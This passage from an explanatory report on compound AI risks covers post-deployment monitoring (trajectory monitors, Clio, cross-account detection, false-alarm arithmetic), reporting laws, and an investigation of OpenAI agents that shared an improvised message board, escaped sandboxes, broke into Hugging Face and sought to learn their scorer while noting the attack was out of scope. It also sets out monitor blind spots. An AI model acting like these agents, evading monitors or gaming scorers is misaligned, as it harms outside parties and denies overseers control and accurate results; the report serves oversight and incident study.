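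For the 200-user trial, a usable condition might require that no severe event occurs in 120,000 sessions, that each of the most dangerous combinations appears in at least 3,000 of those sessions, and that reviewers find nearly all the failures testers planted in the records. Each less serious incident would need an explanation and a tested fix. As in testing, a substantial fix restarts the count of clean sessions. After restoring access, OpenAI kept adjusting its long-task safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the clean weeks under the first, deliberately cautious version are weaker evidence about later versions.

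The developer usually judges whether its own condition has been met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The July account came from OpenAI alone and described a handful of incidents. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event.

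GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, but that the risks also depend on how developers use the models internally. OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations work with its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

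## Monitoring use for harmful combinations

Monitoring means reviewing records of real use for signs of harm. Developers now use AI models for most of this review, because people can't read everything that thousands of users do with a system. Monitoring may reveal a harmful combination that no tester thought of, but only if it examines all the parts together. Each row of the table below covers more activity than the one above it.

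| What the monitor looks at | What becomes visible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | A forbidden command, or a message containing a password | What the agent had read before it acted |
| A trajectory | A hostile web page, then a private file, then an email to a stranger | Work that continues in another session |
| An account | Questions or files that build up over weeks | The same person's other accounts |
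| A group of accounts | Similar or related requests from many accounts | Requests to another company's model |
| Agents sharing a system | Totals and side effects, such as small payments that together exceed a budget | Anything the agents do outside the shared system |

### Single actions and whole trajectories

A monitor that checks one action at a time can block a forbidden command before it runs. But if a hostile web page the agent read ten steps earlier leads it to send a harmful email, the monitor may miss the email because it looks ordinary on its own.

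Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much a wider view helps monitors. They assembled about 6,200 trajectories covering two kinds of attack. In a divided task, the user splits a harmful goal into several requests that each look harmless. In the other kind of attack, hostile instructions arrive in a tool's output, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The researchers adjusted each monitor so that it flagged no more than 10% of the harmless trajectories.

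They also recorded when each monitor raised its first flag. In one trajectory, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag between those two points counts as well timed. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user before the agent had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to protect the passwords.

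The table gives results for four monitors that all ran on the same model, Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks: flagged | Divided tasks: well timed | Hostile instructions: flagged | Hostile instructions: well timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
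| The whole conversation, for a harmful action by the agent | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Selected quotations from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the whole conversation helped, but the monitor that read only one message still caught most attacks. One likely reason is that many of the divided tasks include a step that is harmful in itself, such as the phishing email. A compound risk in which every step is acceptable would be harder for that monitor to catch.

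The dashes mark a monitor whose false-alarm rate could not be held to 10%. It flagged at least 63% of the harmless trajectories in the test of hostile instructions. Those trajectories contained the same hostile text as the harmful ones, but the agent had ignored it. A monitor can therefore distinguish the two by the agent's actions but not by the presence of alarming text.

Nearly all the badly timed flags for divided tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Flagging early may be acceptable if the harm would be irreversible, but it means stopping people on weak evidence. When the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm occurred, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the models tested.

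These figures probably overstate how well the monitors perform. Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, and choosing them on separate data lowered the well-timed share for divided tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools. The attacks were also not designed to evade these particular monitors.

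Developers have begun to monitor whole trajectories. OpenAI designed the monitor for its long-task model to assess both whether each action was allowed and what outcome the series of actions was leading to.

### Finding patterns across conversations with Clio

A person who spreads a project over several weeks may never do anything suspicious in a single session. OpenAI's threat model for biological harm describes this kind of user. Giving a monitor more history doesn't always solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task across several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

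Patterns across many accounts are even harder to find by reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for them in millions of conversations. Each of the system's several steps can lose the evidence of a compound risk.

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic does not keep their data, so their conversations never enter the sample.
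2. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The summary can omit the detail that made the conversation dangerous.
3. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups summaries whose numbers are close. Unusual conversations may end up in the wrong group.
4. A model gives each group a title and a description. For safety work, a model can also score conversations for concern on a scale from 1 to 5.
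5. Authorised staff investigate suspicious groups and can read the conversations behind them.
6. Staff decide on a response, such as closing accounts or improving another safeguard. Anthropic does not punish users automatically for being in a suspicious group, because some of them may be innocent.

In one investigation, Clio found a large group of conversations from different accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

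Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat it often.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts topics, not how well it detects harm. To check harm detection, the researchers compared Clio's concern scores with how often Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements pointed to possible mistakes by the classifiers, which had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications. But the concern scores came from another model, so a kind of harm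 that both the model and the classifiers missed would not appear as a disagreement.

The cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe in detail all involve deliberate misuse. Clio's grouping by topic is well suited to finding misuse, since people who want the same thing tend to ask for similar things. Accidental interactions may be unrelated to topic. Two tools that together corrupt a file could do so for both an accountant and a novelist, and Clio would put their conversations in different groups. An analyst looking for such interactions could instead group sessions by the tools the agent used and the errors that followed.

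Rare conditions are also hard to detect. A condition that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a run of 100,000, which may be too few to form a visible group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

### Detecting a task divided between accounts

Clio analyses conversations after they happen, which is too late to stop a theft, and repeating the whole analysis for every new request would be too slow. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that connects related requests from different accounts as they arrive.

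In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets, presenting the work as small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

In the new system, an ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. Software then compares the request with summaries of groups of earlier requests and adds it to the closest group. If the group collects enough suspicious material, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, another model reads the most relevant excerpts together and decides whether to refuse the request. Because this second review is rare, the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

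Brown and colleagues split cyberattacks into parts, hid the parts among harmless conversations, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The table compares the new monitor with an ordinary one that judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
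| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor had to interrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations to catch 85.0% of attacks, while the ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9.01%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because an attack can do part of its damage before anyone stops it.

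Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. False alarms were common even in their test. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a monitor with a 1.47% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

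Six red teamers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months. Brown and colleagues used the results to improve it, but concluded that a determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task. During the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught people who kept trying variations of the same trick to get past a model's refusals, even when they changed accounts, because the variations resembled each other.

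### Agents that share a system

When several agents share files, accounts or budgets, each agent's trajectory may look acceptable on its own, as with the small payments in *EAIR*'s test. The monitor therefore needs the shared system's records as well as the agents' own.

These records can also show how an agent affects people who never used it. When Claude Mythos Preview ended every user's evaluations instead of only one researcher's, a log listing each evaluation's owner would have shown many people's jobs stopping at the same time. A monitor reading the other users' sessions would have seen only that their jobs had stopped.

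An agent can also leave a note in a shared file that changes what another agent does the next day. To detect this, the developer has to record which agent wrote each file and which agents later read it. Without that record, the two agents' trajectories look unrelated, and grouping trajectories by topic may not put them in the same group.

### When almost every alert is false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful sessions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million sessions include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about 1 alert in 100 points to a harmful session.

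If each alert takes five minutes to review, finding the 99 real cases takes more than 800 hours. Reviewers who see 99 false alarms for every real case may also start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor. Suppose the second check flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and reviewers read only the sessions that both it and the monitor flag. The table shows the results if the two make mistakes independently and if the second check repeats half of the monitor's false alarms.

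| Sessions sent to reviewers | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by both, independent mistakes | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Flagged by both, half of the false alarms repeated | 89 | 5,000 | 2% |

Independent checks raise the share of alerts that are real from 1% to almost half, but reviewers miss 11 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of 1. If the checks share mistakes, reviewers still miss 11 and also have to read about 5,000 false alarms. This could easily happen with two language models that both flag security research as suspicious.

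For compound risks, the list of active tools is a better second signal, because the harm can occur only when certain components are present. If 1% of sessions combine the three permissions needed for the data theft that Willison described, the developer can run the monitor on those sessions alone. They include all 100 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so the monitor raises 99 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Because this check uses the list of tools, text that confuses the monitor won't affect it. However, it only helps with combinations that someone has already identified.

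Developers can also set a monitor to raise fewer alarms. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own red teaming. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. If there were at least 20 million trajectories, the monitor raised at most about one moderate-severity alert per 20,000, a rate at least 20 times lower than the false-alarm rate in the example.

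A monitor that raises few alerts may still miss many problems. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and they may also overlook the combinations that are hardest to detect. Planting known failures and counting how many the monitor misses gives a better estimate, as it does for graders in testing. The developer should also track how often users or outsiders report a problem before the monitor flags it. Several such reports with a common cause suggest a gap in the monitor's coverage.

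An alert also has to reach someone in time to act on it. A delay like the week that passed before OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in can make an accurate monitor useless.

### Activity that monitors cannot see

Privacy limits monitoring because developers should not keep or read more of people's conversations than they need, and because the steps that protect privacy can also remove evidence. When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards groups with few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. A rare compound risk could easily appear in too few conversations to meet such a limit.

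For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts. Removing these safeguards makes rare cases easier to find, but leaves users with less protection and makes the limits on access more important.

*Urania* (2025) describes a successor to Clio with a stronger privacy guarantee. Clio relies largely on language models to leave out personal details, so its level of privacy is hard to state mathematically. Urania uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the published result. In the researchers' tests, it protected privacy better than a simplified version of Clio. The limit on each person's influence also makes Urania unsuitable for finding one dangerous user, because a report that hardly changes when her data is removed can't reveal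 what she did.

Monitoring can't cover openly released models, because anyone can run them on a private computer without leaving a central record. This also limits what companies can learn about the use of models they control. If an attacker ran the weaker model from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiments on his own computer, the company behind the capable model would have no record of the harmful part of the task. Developers of open models have to learn about compound risks from outside reports and their own tests, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

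Records are similarly divided when a user connects services from several companies. The model's developer may see the agent's messages, the email provider sees what left the mailbox, and a third company stores the files. Each may correctly conclude that nothing went wrong on its side. To reconstruct the sequence, the companies would need to share their records and be able to match those from the same session, for example through a common identifier. Sharing records would again raise privacy concerns.

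Many monitors also read an agent's written reasoning, which may become less informative. A model trained to avoid reasoning that monitors flag may learn to stop writing that reasoning down but still take the same actions. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read.

Monitors that judge actions would still work to some extent if records of a model's reasoning became less useful. A developer can measure how much a monitor depends on the reasoning by testing it on planted failures with and without those records. If worrying reasoning becomes less common while harmful actions do not, the records are probably losing their value.

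### Legal duties to monitor and report

Laws in Europe and California require some developers to watch for harm after release or to report it.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
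| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Monitor models after release and report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The underlying duties took effect in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |

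Article 72 of the EU AI Act is the most relevant to compound risks. It requires providers, where relevant, to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. It covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products, so it may not cover a general-purpose coding agent. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even when the rules apply, another company may hold some of the records that providers need for this analysis.

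Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its shortest reporting deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The two days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that never connects the parts of a compound incident may never have to report it.

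SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many useful warnings would not qualify. For example, nobody was hurt when OpenAI's long-task model escaped its sandbox to post a contest entry. A regulator that receives only the worst cases will see few of the near misses that reveal how components interact.

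### What developers have promised

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). How strict this requirement is therefore depends partly on what developers choose to promise.

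Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Nine of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on processes for identifying new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere did best on these processes with 50%, although Cohere's process mostly concerned security vulnerabilities.

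Developers did no better at explaining how they would add a newly found risk to their existing analysis, and ten of the 12 scored 10% or less. Meta scored 75% because it promised to design new tests for new threats. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that supplies one part of a dangerous combination, with a person or another model supplying the rest, might never trigger this process.

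The scores measure written promises, not what developers do. Anthropic's use of Clio, for instance, earns no credit unless the company's framework mentions it, because Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers. They also assessed a version of the framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. A good score can be misleading too, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect.

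A developer that commits in writing to finding compound risks gives outsiders something to check. It could state which levels of activity it monitors, what share of planted failures its reviewers find, and how soon a newly discovered combination becomes a test for the next model.

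## Investigating an incident to find which factors combined

When monitoring or an outside report reveals harm, the developer usually knows what happened but not which factors had to be present. Finding out takes five steps.

1. Preserve the records before anyone repairs or deletes anything.
2. Build a timeline from them.
3. Propose factors that may have contributed.
4. Rerun the events with one factor changed.
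5. Turn the finding into a test for later systems.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to study accidents. It explains which records to keep, how to sort possible causes and what is needed to rerun an incident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for trying these steps because both OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of it.

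### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off its filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. All the agents installed software through the same internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages.

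OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory and reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to enter its systems and copy private data and code.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

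### Preserving the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of record. Activity logs contain everything the model and each part of its harness received and produced. System records identify the exact version of the model, its settings and any recent changes. Tool records describe what each tool allowed the agent to do and the tool's state before, during and after the incident.

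Public reports rarely include this much. In the EchoLeak case, for example, Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second. Investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning to tell which happened.

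Records also have to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. Ezell and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic at the time kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, more than ten weeks after a warning on 8 May. A 30-day limit on OpenAI's research logs would have erased the evidence from May. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents have risky tools, even if nobody has reported an incident.

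Repairs can destroy evidence too. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, it saved the contents before starting an empty replacement. It later encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which was a sensible way to contain the model but meant that METR could not run it.

Investigators should also check how much of the activity their records cover. METR first worked with about 285 trajectories, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check indicated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages from the board. It found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more.

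METR concluded that its agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. In a sample of 100 messages, one could not be traced. This gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the share from missing agents, so the sample only just supports METR's conclusion. Parts of some trajectories were also missing, and METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the activity. METR thought agents were unlikely to have altered the board's records, but could not rule it out.

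### Building the timeline

A timeline should separate what the agents did from what people knew at the time. METR had to reconstruct when the agents acted because the trajectories did not include a time for each action. It looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, estimated the times in between, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The second part depends on OpenAI's account of its own warnings, which began two months before the break-in.

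| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent could not open files it needed and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file there. | None described |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. At about this time, an internal team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access. | None described |
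| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After heavy use by agents made Artifactory fail, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI replaced Artifactory, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
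| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Each of the early warnings could have had an innocent or limited explanation. OpenAI had unintentionally given the 8 May agent an impossible task. Scanning a network is close to what a test of hacking skill requires, so the staff on call on 27 June may have seen it as part of the test, although OpenAI does not give their reasons. The failure on 5 July led responders to a serious software flaw, which they fixed.

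The people who noticed the warnings also worked in different parts of the company. An internal team had seen activity on the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could require several specialist teams. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had also focused on employees' coding work, so it was less useful for research runs.

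The July repair therefore addressed the software flaw and the agents' shared login, but left the other conditions in place. Agents reached the internet again within two days of the replacement and started a new message board later the same day. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board and internet route existed. It found that training had reinforced the use of improvised ways to communicate, which emptying the board did not undo.

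Tracing the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents took records from both companies. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that an OpenAI address had appeared in its investigation.

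### Proposing the factors

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three categories. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice or understand something, or to make or carry out a suitable decision. The term "cognitive" describes behaviour here and does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does. A cause can belong in more than one category, and the categories are meant to suggest explanations and fixes.

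OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. Its account also supports adding the models' skill at cyberattacks, the reduced safeguards, and the shared service as factors. The table lists all six factors, with a rerun that could test each.

| Factor | Category | What it may have contributed | Change to make in a rerun |
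|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Contextual | A reason to look for other routes to success | Use only tasks that a model has solved |
| Persistence | System and contextual | Time and willingness to keep looking | Allow less reasoning |
| Messages between agents | Contextual | Shared discoveries and encouragement | Keep the service but block the messages |
| Cyber skill | System | The ability to get past barriers | Use a less skilled model |
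| Reduced safeguards | System | Fewer instructions and checks against going out of bounds | Restore one safeguard |
| Shared service | Contextual | A place to meet and a route to the internet | Give each agent a separate copy |

A separate copy of Artifactory would also stop the agents from exchanging messages there. Blocking the messages while keeping the service shared would show how much the communication alone mattered.

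The agents' reasoning helps identify the kind of cognitive error. METR found that agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but usually continued. This looks like a failure of decision-making, so clearer instructions about the limits of the task might not have been enough. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That reasoning includes two of OpenAI's three factors. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

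The three categories describe the agent and its circumstances, but have no obvious place for an important part of this case, the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues use as an example has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. An investigation of an AI developer needs both levels too, or it may explain why the agents misbehaved without explaining why nobody stopped them.

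### Evidence that the factors combined

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved across many attempts. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

An unsolved task may still be possible. METR notes that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete using the specified weakness. This is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because models sometimes reached a correct answer in another way. With either figure, impossible tasks would still be strongly associated with the message board.

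OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This would plausibly matter most for impossible tasks. A persistent agent eventually finishes a solvable task and stops, but on an impossible task it runs out of legitimate ideas, and further persistence gives it more time to try forbidden ones.

The published results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Use of the board increased both on hard tasks and with longer reasoning, which could happen even if the two factors had separate effects. To measure their interaction, OpenAI would need to compare solved and unsolved tasks at both low and high levels of reasoning, as in the factorial designs described earlier. It could start with its existing records.

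The evidence that the messages had an effect is mostly about timing. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% joined it. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers and another repeated it and posted the method. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have made the same discovery independently within a few hours, though some might have attacked Hugging Face anyway. METR also judged that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

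The timing and the agents' reasoning don't explain why other agents stayed out. The experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board. OpenAI chose which trajectories to give METR based on contact with the board or signs of the attack, so METR had no comparison group. Perrow complained about the same gap in accident investigations. The agents that stayed out may have had solvable tasks or less time, or they may never have seen the messages.

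### Rerunning with one factor changed

A rerun of the incident should use the same model version, settings and software environment. Investigators first repeat the events many times without changing anything, because an agent may act differently on each attempt. If the harm recurs, they can remove a factor and see whether the harm stops or becomes less frequent. If it doesn't, its absence after a change is not evidence that the change prevented it.

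Six factors that can each be present or absent have 64 combinations, but removing one factor at a time requires testing only seven, including the original with all six present. A factor is essential if removing it ends the harm rather than only making it rarer.

This shortcut can fail when one factor can replace another. On 26 May, agents reached the internet both through Artifactory and through a second service that gave some research runs limited web access. Suppose investigators block each route in turn, and the agents use the other one each time. The harm rate stays the same in both tests, so neither route seems to matter, even though the agents need at least one of them. Investigators would have to block both routes at once to discover this. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when it blocked the flaws it knew about and agents found another.

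OpenAI has published one partial rerun. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original when the model had the harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that the reduced safeguards mattered a great deal, since a model's tendency to leave its task can depend heavily on its instructions and surrounding software.

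The new rate is less than 1% of the original rate, which is different from less than 1% of runs. If the model originally compromised outside systems in 20% of runs, the new rate would be below 0.2%, and confirming that would take about 1,500 runs with no failures. OpenAI has not published the original rate, the number of runs or the name of the model. The harness and the system prompt also changed together, so the comparison does not show which change made the difference. Testing two more conditions, each with only one of the changes, could show this.

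METR could not try any of these variations with the research model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete trajectories, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. For a deeper investigation, METR recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model changes. For the research model, they could leave out the training runs in which agents used improvised message boards. This would help show whether the habit came from those runs, but retraining a large model could be very expensive.

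Any rerun of this incident also needs a sealed environment with imitations of Hugging Face and other outside services, because a successful rerun with real internet access could be a second attack.

### METR's account of the motive

OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the tasks' solutions online. METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat but concludes that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version did not check for this.

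If METR is right, the agents' mistaken expectation was a seventh factor. If they had known how the scorer worked, they could have submitted their answers and stopped. The attack on Hugging Face might then not have happened, but OpenAI would have seen falsely high scores and might have overestimated its models' skills. The two explanations also imply different precautions, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but agents that wanted information about the scorer would still have had a reason to search.

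METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most had both motives. The main motive appeared to be the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The results favour METR's explanation, but not by enough to dismiss OpenAI's. Investigators could rerun the agents, telling them exactly how the scorer works and changing nothing else, to see whether they still search for a way into other systems.

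METR's investigation had other limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's version on the LessWrong forum, welcomed the investigation but objected that the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow.

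OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, this left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

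The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the trajectories, many of which were millions of tokens long. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The message count and the overall sequence of events are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' goals.

### Was the combination rare?

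The full incident may well have been rare. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. But many of the conditions behind it had already occurred together. By May, agents in training had faced impossible tasks, left messages for each other and reached the internet. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project used exposed credentials to create content on Hugging Face. In June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation shared information through Artifactory and gained administrator control of it.

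OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Agents in one such run also became more likely to probe systems outside their tasks. They were sometimes rewarded when they succeeded, which could make them do it again.

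With thousands of persistent agents working on impossible tasks around a shared service, one of them was likely to start a message board even if the first founder had not. METR found that agents started two separate boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that these models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May.

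"Rare" reasonably describes the damage to Hugging Face, but not the pattern that led to it. The incident may have been "unexpected" to OpenAI's leaders, but responders had already found agents using the board during ExploitGym on 27 June. OpenAI's planned changes are broader than one would expect after an isolated accident. They include tighter network restrictions across its research systems, stronger sandboxes and monitoring of agents' reasoning in training, evaluation and employees' coding work.

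### Turning the finding into a test

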